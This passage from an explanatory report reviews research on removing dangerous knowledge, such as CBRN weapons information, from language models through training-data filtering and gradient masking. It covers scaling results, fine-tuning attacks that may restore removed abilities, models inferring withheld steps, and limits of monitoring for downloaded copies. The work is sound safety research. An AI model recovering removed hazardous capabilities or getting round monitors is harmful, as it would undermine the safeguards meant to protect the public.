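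Larger models may acquire the capability anyway. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same for filtering and GRAM in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But both studies compared each model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In a blog post about GRAM, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters for misuse.

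Their evidence on fine-tuning is also limited. They used about 0.5 million tokens at every model size, while O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. For a larger model, that fixed amount is a smaller share of its training data, so part of the apparent gain in robustness comes from a relatively weaker attack.

A very capable model could learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. A model might also infer what its developer withheld. If it knows enough chemistry, for example, it might work out a missing step in a process, though it couldn't deduce the year an organisation was founded. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help then, because the model would have to reason at length, which gives a monitor more text to check. That benefit depends on someone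 monitoring the model, so it wouldn't apply to a downloaded copy.

None of these filtering or masking studies directly tests whether a model can infer the knowledge it was kept from learning. Researchers could ask a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model questions whose answers follow from the science left in the training data, and vary how long both can reason. If the filtered model caught up as reasoning time increased, it would probably be inferring what it had never read.

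### What developers have disclosed

Shilov and colleagues write that frontier developers increasingly filter their training data, citing documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. Rathi and Radford also say that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. Neither paper states what each company removed or how much its models' abilities changed, so it is still unclear whether any released frontier model has had a dangerous capability removed, rather than being trained to refuse requests for it.

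Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models uses GRAM and that Anthropic isn't sure any ever will. Nobody has yet tested how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The clearest measurement from a frontier developer comes from Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered one 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the 8.7 points above chance. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant drop. The researchers trained both models, which they describe as medium-sized, from scratch for the experiment, and don't say whether Anthropic released either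 one. They left open how much of the lost ability fine-tuning could restore.
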